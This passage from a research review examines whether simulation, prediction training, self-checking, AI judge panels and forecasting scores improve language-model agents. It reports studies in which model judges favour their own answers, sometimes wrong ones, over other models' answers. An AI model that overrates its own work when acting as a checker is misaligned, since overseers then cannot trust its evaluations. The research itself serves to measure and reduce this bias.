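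In one game, the agent had to find a watch and put it in a safe. Without notes, Qwen-27B searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same 12 shelves again and never found the watch. With self-simulation, it imagined watches on an armchair and a dresser. The armchair had none, but the agent went on to search other plausible places and found the watch in a drawer. Across all games, self-simulation lowered the share of moves that returned to a place already visited from 39% to 32% and shortened the average game from 17.3 steps to 13.7. When the agent followed a simulation that placed the missing object somewhere new, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with a 16% success rate for first visits without notes.

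Chen and Chen attribute the difference between single decisions and full games to the length of the history. Late in a game, the model has to connect a short command such as "go to shelf 3" with something it read many steps earlier. Simulating a return to the shelf acts as a reminder, because it repeats what the agent saw there next to the command. This fits the earlier finding that models often fail to use knowledge they have. Half of the single decisions came within the first three steps, when there was little to remember.

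Two details of the experiment probably contributed too. The program that graded single decisions knew where every object was, so a sensible guess about where to look earned no credit unless it was right. Over a full game, sensible guesses save steps even if most of them fail. The prompt also contained only the last ten steps, which may be why the agent searched 12 shelves twice. So some of the benefit of recalled observations may come from restoring facts that were no longer in the prompt.

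The reminder a simulation provides has to concern the right action. Shuffling Qwen-27B's simulations among the candidate actions lowered its win rate by 14.2 points. For Gemma-31B, adding self-simulation to ratings without notes raised the win rate by 6.0 points, but the ratings alone had lowered it. With the complete procedure, Gemma-31B won one game fewer than when it acted directly, and it used much more computation.

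These results come from one text environment with fixed rules, three open models and simulations of a single step. The full games used only one random seed. Websites change in less predictable ways, so WebDreamer's simulations may have given the agent new information as well as reminders. Chen and Chen suggest running the same placebo controls on web agents next.

### A placebo for training

Developers also train agents to predict the results of their actions, expecting better predictions to produce better decisions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this training against placebo controls. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld and rewarded one copy for predicting the true next observation, another for matching a real observation from an unrelated moment, and a third by coin flip.

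| Training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting the game but improved its play nearly as much. Even training on random rewards more than doubled the success rate in a single attempt. All three trained copies attempted far fewer invalid actions and got stuck in loops less often, and neither improvement requires accurate predictions. Correct targets still helped, since the copy trained on them won most often in a single attempt. But when the researchers removed the list of valid actions from the prompt, that copy succeeded in only 9.0% of attempts, while each of the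 others succeeded in more than 14%.

The model was older and small, and it failed most tasks before training, so it had a lot of basic skill to gain. The experiment still shows why an agent's improvement after prediction training, such as the one Qwen-AgentWorld reports, doesn't prove that better predictions caused it.

### When better predictions don't lead to better decisions

Most details of a prediction have no effect on the choice of action. A simulation of the Lisbon traveller's connection could describe the terminal, the shops and the weather correctly and still leave out passport control. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) isolates this problem in a small grid game where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The study uses simple predictive models instead of language models. Half of the 12 numbers describing the game, including the position of a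 distracting object, are irrelevant to the task.

The researchers added errors either to the relevant numbers or to the irrelevant ones. Two models whose total errors differed by only 1% reached the goal in 97% and 37% of games. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for errors on the relevant numbers alone, where −1 would mean that more error always went with less success. Most of these models had artificial errors, though, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven that had learned the game from data. A separate model, trained only on random moves, failed every game because its training data rarely showed an agent picking up the key. It predicted that step wrongly, but this hardly affected its average error.

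WorldEvolver, a system for language agents, has the same gap between prediction and success. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed it to improve its predictions during use without retraining the model. It stores the real results of past actions, writes rules from its wrong predictions and withholds low-confidence predictions. With Gemma-4-26B, the stored results and rules raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 3.6% to 52.9% on ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% on ScienceWorld.

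The effect on success was much smaller. The researchers gave each agent five attempts per task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They tested two styles of agent in both games. With the complete system, Gemma-4-26B solved about two percentage points more ALFWorld tasks and about eight points more ScienceWorld tasks than it did without a world model. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better in two of the four comparisons and slightly worse in the other two, with overlapping confidence intervals in all four. When the researchers cleared Gemma's stored experience before each new episode, exact predictions on ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. Clearing it before each new task lowered success there by only 1.1 points. An agent can often recover from a wrong prediction after seeing the real result, and because its experience was cleared only between tasks, it could still learn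 from earlier attempts at the same task.

An agent can also do worse with bad predictions than with none. In a test from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), an agent with simple rules and no simulation scored 5.0. Planning with a language model's predictions scored 0.0, and planning with a verified program that simulated the environment scored 7.5, the same as planning with the environment itself. The language model's result is hard to interpret because the software treated any prediction it couldn't parse as "no change", and the planner searched only two steps ahead instead of three.

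No program can supply the next state when it depends on what other people are about to do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this with records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the next board. It got the whole board right 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given just the agent's own, as in a real game. With just the agent's orders, accuracy was only 1.8% in the phases when armies move and fight. Larger models and longer histories helped little. Accuracy fell less on the prediction market Polymarket, where the same model correctly predicted the direction of the next hour's price change 65.5% of the time with all traders' orders and 60.2% with only the agent's.

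The models also overestimated how well their plans would work. Choosing the best-looking simulation can cause this even if the simulations are right on average. Suppose three options each have a 60% chance of success, and each simulation independently estimates that chance as 50% or 70%, with equal probability. At least one estimate will be 70% in seven cases out of eight. The chosen option's predicted chance is 67.5% on average, but its real chance is 60%. More options make the overestimate larger.

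### Agents that could simulate perfectly

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) eliminated inaccurate predictions by giving agents an exact copy of the environment, where they could try an action without affecting the real one. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a house, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes onto targets. They tested nine models, all now out of date, with no simulator, with an optional one and with instructions to simulate every action before taking it.

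| Model | Episodes in which it used the optional simulator | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with required simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
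| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Five of the nine models used the optional simulator in fewer than 30% of episodes. Access to it lowered success for six models, made no difference for one and helped two slightly. Perfect foresight did help GPT-5 on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

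Required simulation lowered success for every model, but the comparison is partly unfair because each simulation took one of the 15 turns in an episode. GPT-4o-mini used 12.3 of its average 14.4 turns for simulation, which left about two for real actions. Its drop in success from 27% to 4% therefore doesn't show that the simulations misled it. The turn limit may also explain some of the losses with the optional simulator.

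Qian and colleagues compared runs with and without the simulator to find out what went wrong, using GPT-4o to label most of the cases. They found problems in deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. All three could arise in the Lisbon flight example even if the airline gave the agent an exact copy of its booking system.

The agent first has to recognise when a simulation is worthwhile. Rebooking is worth trying in the copy because it permanently gives up the afternoon seat, while simulating a seat search wastes time because the search does no harm. The models in the study showed little sign of making this distinction. Some hardly ever simulated, and Llama-4-Maverick simulated in almost every episode without benefiting.

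An accurate result can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Agents often simulated only the option they already favoured and took the result as confirmation. If the agent tries the evening flight in the copy and gets a valid ticket, it learns that the booking works, but not whether London would be better. This problem was clearest in a separate test with questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator. Vague requests produced ambiguous images, which confused the models further. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

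Finally, the agent has to turn the result into an action. Many agents kept simulating and revising their plans without making progress. In the Lisbon flight example, an agent could test one rebooking after another until someone else took the last two evening seats. Episodes with more simulations succeeded less often, although this may be partly because agents simulated more on harder tasks.

Chen and Chen's agents benefited from true observations partly because they didn't have to make these decisions. The software obtained a result for every candidate, placed it next to the action and prompted for a rating. The models and tasks also differed, but the contrast suggests that developers shouldn't leave the use of a simulator entirely to the agent.

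### Warnings from a model trained on the environment

In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to choose what advice to give an agent and when. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an action, a trained Qwen3.5-27B model commented on it, and Claude kept or changed the action. The researchers first varied how far ahead the comments covered.

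| Comment at every step | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite (websites) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| The next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Events up to the end of the task | 65.6% | 71.1% |

Comments that stopped at the next subgoal worked best on both benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, they were much more useful than predictions of the next observation, which rarely reveal whether a plan is going wrong. On the website benchmark, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

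Most comments didn't change Claude's action. Of those that did, 76.8% were warnings that the action would fail or make no progress, compared with 29.0% of those that didn't. Wang and colleagues then gave Claude only the warnings. Success on ScienceWorld was 65.2%, almost as high as with all the comments, and the average number of calls to Claude per task fell from 36.5 to 26.7. On websites, success with only the warnings was 72.9%, hardly more than with no advice.

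The researchers therefore trained a new version, the Pitfall Anticipation World Model, to give a warning only when it predicted a problem. They ran Claude several times on each training task. Another copy of Claude compared failed runs with successful ones, marked the steps where the failed runs went wrong and wrote a warning for each. The researchers trained the model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it when the agent completed the task. With the model's warnings, Claude's success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9% on ScienceWorld and from 72.7% to 80.4% on WebArena-Lite.

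The balance between silence and warnings affected the success rate. Few steps in the original examples had warnings, and a model trained on those examples warned at only 3.2% of steps on ScienceWorld, with a success rate of 67.2%. After the researchers removed many of the silent examples, the best version before reinforcement learning warned at 26.4% of steps and reached 72.3%. A version that warned at 47.0% of steps did slightly worse, at 69.9%.

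These warnings gave Claude new information, because the pitfall model had learned from 708 other ScienceWorld tasks and 647 other web tasks in the same environments. Simpler uses of real experience also helped. Just showing Claude a successful run of a similar task raised its ScienceWorld success rate to 70.2%, which was nearly two-thirds of the gain from the pitfall model's warnings. On the web tasks, the same method reached only 73.3%, but the pitfall model had an advantage there because no other method received reinforcement learning. On ScienceWorld, several competing methods received it too, and the pitfall model still did best.

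The trained model also improved other agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, without further training. It still needs a record of how tasks in the environment succeed and fail. An airline could build that record from thousands of past rebookings, but a traveller's own agent wouldn't have one when it first dealt with that airline.

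## When does a model fail to catch its own mistakes?

A self-check needs no record of past rebookings, but it helps only if the model rejects its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right, and a checker passes 95% of the right ones. If the checker also passes 80% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 answers, 665 right and 240 wrong ones pass, so 73.5% of accepted answers are right. If it passes only 30% of the wrong ones, 90 wrong answers pass, and 88.1% of accepted answers are right. The share of wrong answers that pass is called the false acceptance rate. A checker's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this rate, because a checker that passed everything would still be correct on 70% of the answers.

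If a model revises its answers instead of rejecting them, a bad check can lower its accuracy. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, then corrects 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains 60 right answers and loses 70, so accuracy falls from 70% to 69%. At the same two rates, a model that starts at 90% falls to 83%, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. This may partly explain why GPT-4 lost more than six points on word problems when Huang and colleagues had it review answers that were nearly all right.

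### The same model, a relative or an unrelated one

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how the value of checking an answer depends on which model checks it. The study used 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine sets of problems. Three sets were computer-generated: logic formulas, Sudoku puzzles and products of two matrices. The others covered grade-school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and exam questions in the sciences and social sciences. The checker read a problem and an answer, reasoned step by step, and wrote "correct" or "incorrect".

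Lu and colleagues defined verifier gain as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. It is how much a solver would improve if it kept producing new answers until one passed. In the invented example, the gain is 3.5 points for the first checker and 18.1 for the second. The researchers tested this on 144 pairs of solver and checker, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and the calculated gains predicted the actual ones well.

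Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a check by another model of the same family, and most from a check by a different family. The strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, gained almost nothing from self-checking. Better solvers were more accurate checkers overall, but they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family. The prompt described every answer as a student's, so the models weren't told which model had written it.

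Reasoning models may miss their own mistakes partly because they already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes left in a finished Qwen3 solution have usually passed one check by the same model. Across 108 pairs of solver and checker models from different families, checkers also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

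The comparison probably makes unrelated checkers look better than they are, though. If a solver is right 90% of the time, even a perfect check can add only 10 percentage points, while the same check can add 60 points for a solver that is right 40% of the time. A strong model therefore has little room to improve accuracy when it checks its own answers, and often has much more when it checks answers from other model families. A strong model's remaining mistakes also tend to be on the hardest questions, where any checker would struggle. To separate these effects, a test has to give the same judge its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers to the same question.

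### Does a model favour its own answers?

Research on self-preference, a judge model's tendency to overrate its own work, has moved towards such tests. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own texts, the more it favoured them. But a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time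 on factual questions. Both mathematics results can hold because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one. Weaker models made more mistakes but tended to prefer their wrong answers less often.

A judge that gets a question wrong might accept any plausible wrong answer to it, not only its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On the factual questions that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, it gave its own answer an average 62% probability of being the better one, 19 points more than it gave the replacements. GPT-4, by contrast, favoured its own inferior news summaries less than those of other models.

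Across 37,448 comparisons with 16 models, the replacements accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. So most false acceptances in these tests happened because the question was difficult. An agent with this problem needs a checker that can solve the questions the agent gets wrong, and a neutral checker that fails the same questions won't help much.

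Self-preference is easier to find when questions have no single correct answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, with a mean difference of 1.22 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the mean difference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

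All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality can't explain differences between their rankings. But the standard is the opinion of seven other models, not of physicians. A model that favors thorough answers will probably both write them and rank them highly, so the result may reflect consistent preferences more than recognition of its own work. Roytburg and colleagues also found that their control removed nearly all the self-preference in mathematics but only about two-thirds of it on questions about common misconceptions.

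The bias varies a lot between models. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one set of open-ended requests, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings. A judge may also favor answers from a related model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found this preference in nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based models.

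Hiding the author's name doesn't eliminate the bias. Names were already hidden in the main medical test, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by 0.094 places. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have the judge reason before its verdict. Doing so substantially reduced the preference for wrong answers in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but when Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit was inconsistent and Qwen models often became more biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies answer style and the judge's later training data as other factors that developers can change to reduce the bias.

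### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model that can recognise an error may still not react to it in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in the user's message and, in a separate version, at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Some errors were trivial, such as giving 3 as the sum of 1 and 1, and others came from real solutions to mathematics problems.

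Tsui calculated the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%, because it corrects its own errors half as often. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, since the error and the question were the same in both cases.

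Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. Typical instruction-following examples don't contain words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers. Training data for reasoning models contains dozens of these words per example. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some handled errors better in their own text than in other text. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

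Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% in reasoning mode. All the texts contained an error, so these percentages don't measure how often "Wait" might lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tests that use inserted errors also overstate what an agent could gain. Tsui took real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had missed these because the mistakes were in their own output. For the other nine-tenths or so, the model either lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it even when the mistake appeared to be someone else's.

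### Reviewing without the original reasoning

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation also reads the reasoning that produced it. If the agent working on the Lisbon flight has written that Frankfurt handles connections well, that sentence is in its input when it judges the 55-minute connection. An obvious remedy is to start a new conversation and show the reviewer only the finished plan.

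*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five inserted errors, and the same model reviewed them under four conditions. The last column combines the two before it into an F1 score, which is high only if the reviewer finds many errors and raises few false alarms.

| What the reviewer sees | Errors found | Reported problems that were inserted errors | F1 |
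|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, finished text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A review in a new conversation clearly beat a second review in the old one, but did not clearly beat a single review there. The model missed most of the errors in all four conditions. The results also varied a lot between runs, and the new conversation ranked first in only one of three. Song left out one run of the single review because the records might not have been the model's unedited output. Including it would have made the new conversation's advantage over the single review statistically significant.

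The test may understate the benefit of hiding the reasoning. Song inserted the errors, so the original conversation probably contained no argument for them. When an agent makes its own mistake, the conversation contains the reasoning that led to it.

### Facts and steps that are no easier to check

Some tasks are easier to check than to solve, and others are not. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, gains from checking were larger for Sudoku, logic formulas and the two sets of mathematics problems. To solve a logic formula, a model has to search for values that satisfy it, while a checker only has to go through the clauses one by one. Ordinary step-by-step checking offers no similar shortcut for the product of two matrices, or for questions about common sense, science or society, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Self-checking, however, brought little gain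 on any of the tasks.

If the solver and the checker both lack a fact, such as the length of the queue at passport control, nothing in the checker's reasoning conflicts with the wrong answer. The tested remedy is to supply the missing fact, as the true observations did in Chen and Chen's household game.

In *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can identify faulty reasoning in single steps when they have all the premises. They collected 232 kinds of fallacy from academic books and wrote ten faulty and ten sound steps for each, with GPT-4 drafting the faulty ones and experts correcting them. One kind is denying the antecedent, as in "If the flight is cancelled, the traveller will be late. The flight isn't cancelled, so she won't be late." Models had to classify each step as correct or incorrect.

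Most models of that period were right 60% to 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4 reached 87.7%. Most also did worse on errors of logical form, such as the one about the flight, than on errors of content, such as irrelevant evidence. Giving them definitions of the fallacies didn't seem to help. These models are long out of date, but the arithmetic for long arguments still applies. If a checker judges each step with 87.7% accuracy and its errors are independent, it judges all ten steps of an argument correctly only 27% of the time.

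When the steps follow exact rules, a program, rather than the model, can check them. Using a program this way more than doubled GPT-4's success on the Blocksworld problems that Kambhampati and colleagues describe.

### Choosing among many candidates

Producing more answers gives an imperfect checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a checker passes 5% of wrong answers. If a solver produces 20 wrong answers to a question and the checker's errors are independent, at least one wrong answer passes 64% of the time. The agent then accepts the answer whose error the checker was least able to detect. The problem is probably worse when one model does both jobs, because the errors it tends to make when solving are also the ones it is likely to accept when checking.

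In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had two recent models choose among eight of their own answers to each of 86 competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer for 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one for only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the improvement possible with perfect selection, compared with 43% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The better solver lost more right answers through poor selection than the weaker one did.

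A stronger checker from another model family raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These differences are only suggestive because they amount to three and two problems out of 86.

A larger experiment with the same comparison is Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*. Shu sampled seven answers per question from one model, counted each as a right or wrong vote, and replaced one vote with a checker's verdict. A single replacement can change the majority only if the vote was four to three. If three votes were right, a right verdict rescues the answer when it replaces one of the four wrong votes, which happens with probability 4/7. If four were right, a wrong verdict spoils the answer when it replaces one of those four, again with probability 4/7. The change in accuracy on these close questions is therefore

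4/7 × (A × a − B × b)

where A is the share of close questions with three right votes, a is how often the checker is right on them, B is the share with four right votes, and b is how often the checker is wrong on those.

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini supplied the seven answers to each mathematics problem, and the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked them. The values were A = 0.559, a = 0.939, B = 0.441 and b = 0.231, which gives a gain of 24.2 points on close questions. About a tenth of the votes were close, so accuracy over all questions rose by only 2.5 points. When Shu reversed the roles, the weaker checker lowered accuracy on close questions by 11.2 points.

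The exercise uses the answer key to count votes, so no agent could run it in practice. Shu therefore repeated the analysis with an ordinary vote, in which the checker adds its own answer. The strong checker still gained 15.0 points on close questions, while the weak one's loss shrank to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. A weak checker's wrong answer is usually one that no other vote supports, so it rarely wins.

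Checks by the same model added little. With votes counted as right or wrong, an extra sample from GPT-4o-mini made no net difference, and asking it to verify carefully did not reliably help either. Its extra samples were right 65% of the time overall but only 44% of the time on close questions, the only ones where another vote could change the result. A different model can have the same weakness when used as the checker. In a small programming test, GPT-4.1-mini was right 87% of the time overall but on only five of the 14 close votes, and its verdicts lowered accuracy there.

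These results favour a checker that is strong on the questions the solver finds hard, regardless of its model family. The checker also has to suit the solver's output. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* reports only marginal gains when a general scoring model guided a model trained for specific reasoning tasks. This is one argument for training the solver to check itself.

### Panels of judges

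If one checker is unreliable, a developer can ask several and take a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, they chose the more plausible explanation of a short story. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. In a fourth task, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses to a request.

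| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Better response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

The last column uses the same formula as for correlated branches. On the first task, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Without an answer key, a developer can't identify the best single judge in advance, so the panel is still a reasonable choice.

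Some of the shared errors may be disagreements with the human majority on ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity doesn't explain most of them. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Kohli tried several remedies:

- Mixing families hardly helped. Errors of judges from different families had an average correlation of 0.389, compared with about 0.436 for judges from the same one. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.9 votes.
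- Reasoning before the verdict made the errors more alike, with a correlation of 0.456, and lowered the panel's accuracy on the first task from 72.0% to 69.2%.
- Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.
- Removing one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised accuracy by 1.3 points, because its errors closely matched those of other judges.

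Panels of people appeared to be worth twice as many votes, between 4.0 and 5.8. But that estimate is based on ten labels drawn at random from the 100 for each item, so it doesn't account for particular people tending to make the same mistakes across items.

Disagreement among the judges was a useful warning of error, as it was among an agent's branches. On the first task, accuracy was 90.9% when all nine judges gave the same answer and 63.1% when they didn't. Unanimity is still weaker evidence than it seems. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer, but these nine did on 29 of the 319 items where they were unanimous.

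## How forecasting questions can test a claimed improvement

Several branches or judges can agree on a wrong answer, so a test of branching or self-checking needs a source of correct answers that no model influences. Questions about future events provide one. If a developer asks an agent today whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, no model can have memorised the answer, and the bank's decision will settle it. The agent answers with a probability, so the test also detects overconfidence. If events it calls 95% likely happen only 70% of the time, its score drops even though it was usually right.

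### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 65% that the Lisbon traveller makes her connection scores 0.1225 if she makes it and 0.4225 if she misses it. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating their true belief. Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability q but states f. Its expected score is

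q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated probability, and (f − q)² is smallest when f = q. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Its expected value is q + f(1 − 2q), so an agent that believes 70% would minimize it by stating 100%.

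The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and values closer to zero are better. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. For an event that happens, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% worsens the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log score from −2.3 to −4.6.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) recommends reporting both scores along with calibration, because each has a weakness. The average Brier score gives little weight to rare events. In one of the paper's examples, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but adds nothing on the coin tosses scores 0.125. A forecaster who improves only on the coin tosses, lowering the score on those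 questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better overall score of about 0.1.

Judging forecasts by calibration alone can favour a less informed forecaster. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals elect a pope, and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. These forecasts are more useful but less well calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster (0.0085) ahead of the first (0.0099).

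### Averaging helps by arithmetic alone

Suppose three runs of an agent give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. The runs score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, a mean of 0.117. Their average forecast, 0.7, scores 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts. For any set of forecasts pᵢ with average p̄,

mean of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + mean of (pᵢ − p̄)²

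If the event doesn't happen, the runs' mean score is 0.517 and the average forecast scores 0.49, so the gain is the same. The average forecast therefore beats the runs' mean score whenever the runs disagree, even if they do so at random. It doesn't necessarily beat the best run, which scored 0.01 in the example.

A branching method that combines several probabilities into one benefits from averaging even if the branching itself adds nothing. This gain can be large enough to be mistaken for a benefit of branching. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 forecast each of 200 difficult questions eight times, with a mean standard deviation of 0.08 between runs. Averaging eight runs with that much variation lowers the expected Brier score by at least 0.0056. The gain is probably smaller on ordinary questions,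 since the researchers chose these partly because another model's forecasts had varied on them. To show that branching helps, a developer has to compare it with the average of the same number of plain forecasts.

### Designing the comparison

A fair test uses the same model, questions, evidence and forecast date for every procedure. The evidence can affect scores a lot. In tests by Liptay and colleagues, Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 when it did its own research and 0.153 when it relied on summaries from another system. The simplest solution is to collect the evidence once and give every procedure the same text. This design doesn't measure whether a method leads to better searches, so a second test could let every procedure search with the same budget.

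| Arm | Procedure | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | one plain forecast | – |
| Plain average | average of eight plain forecasts | gain over a single forecast from averaging |
| Branching | eight imagined courses of events, combined into one probability | gain over the plain average from branching |
| Self-validation | a draft forecast that the model criticises and revises | gain over the plain average from checking |
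| Both | fewer branches, which the model checks before combining them | gain over branching or checking alone |

The last four arms should use about the same number of tokens. A sixth arm could replace the imagined events with equally long neutral text, like the generic notes in Chen and Chen's household game. If that arm did as well as branching, the content of the branches would not explain the gain.

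Before any question resolves, the developer should write down the prompts, the number of branches, the rule for combining them, the main score and the main comparison. The developer also has to specify whether to count a missing forecast as 50% or remove the question from every arm. Without a written plan, a developer can keep trying versions until one succeeds by luck. If 20 versions are no better than plain averaging and each has an independent 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

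### How many questions the test needs

The analysis should compare the arms question by question, because some questions are hard for all of them. But even a paired comparison depends heavily on luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one arm states 0.7 while another states 0.6. The first arm's squared error is lower by 0.01 on average, but on this one question it is lower by 0.07 if the event happens and higher by 0.13 if it doesn't.

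The number of questions needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

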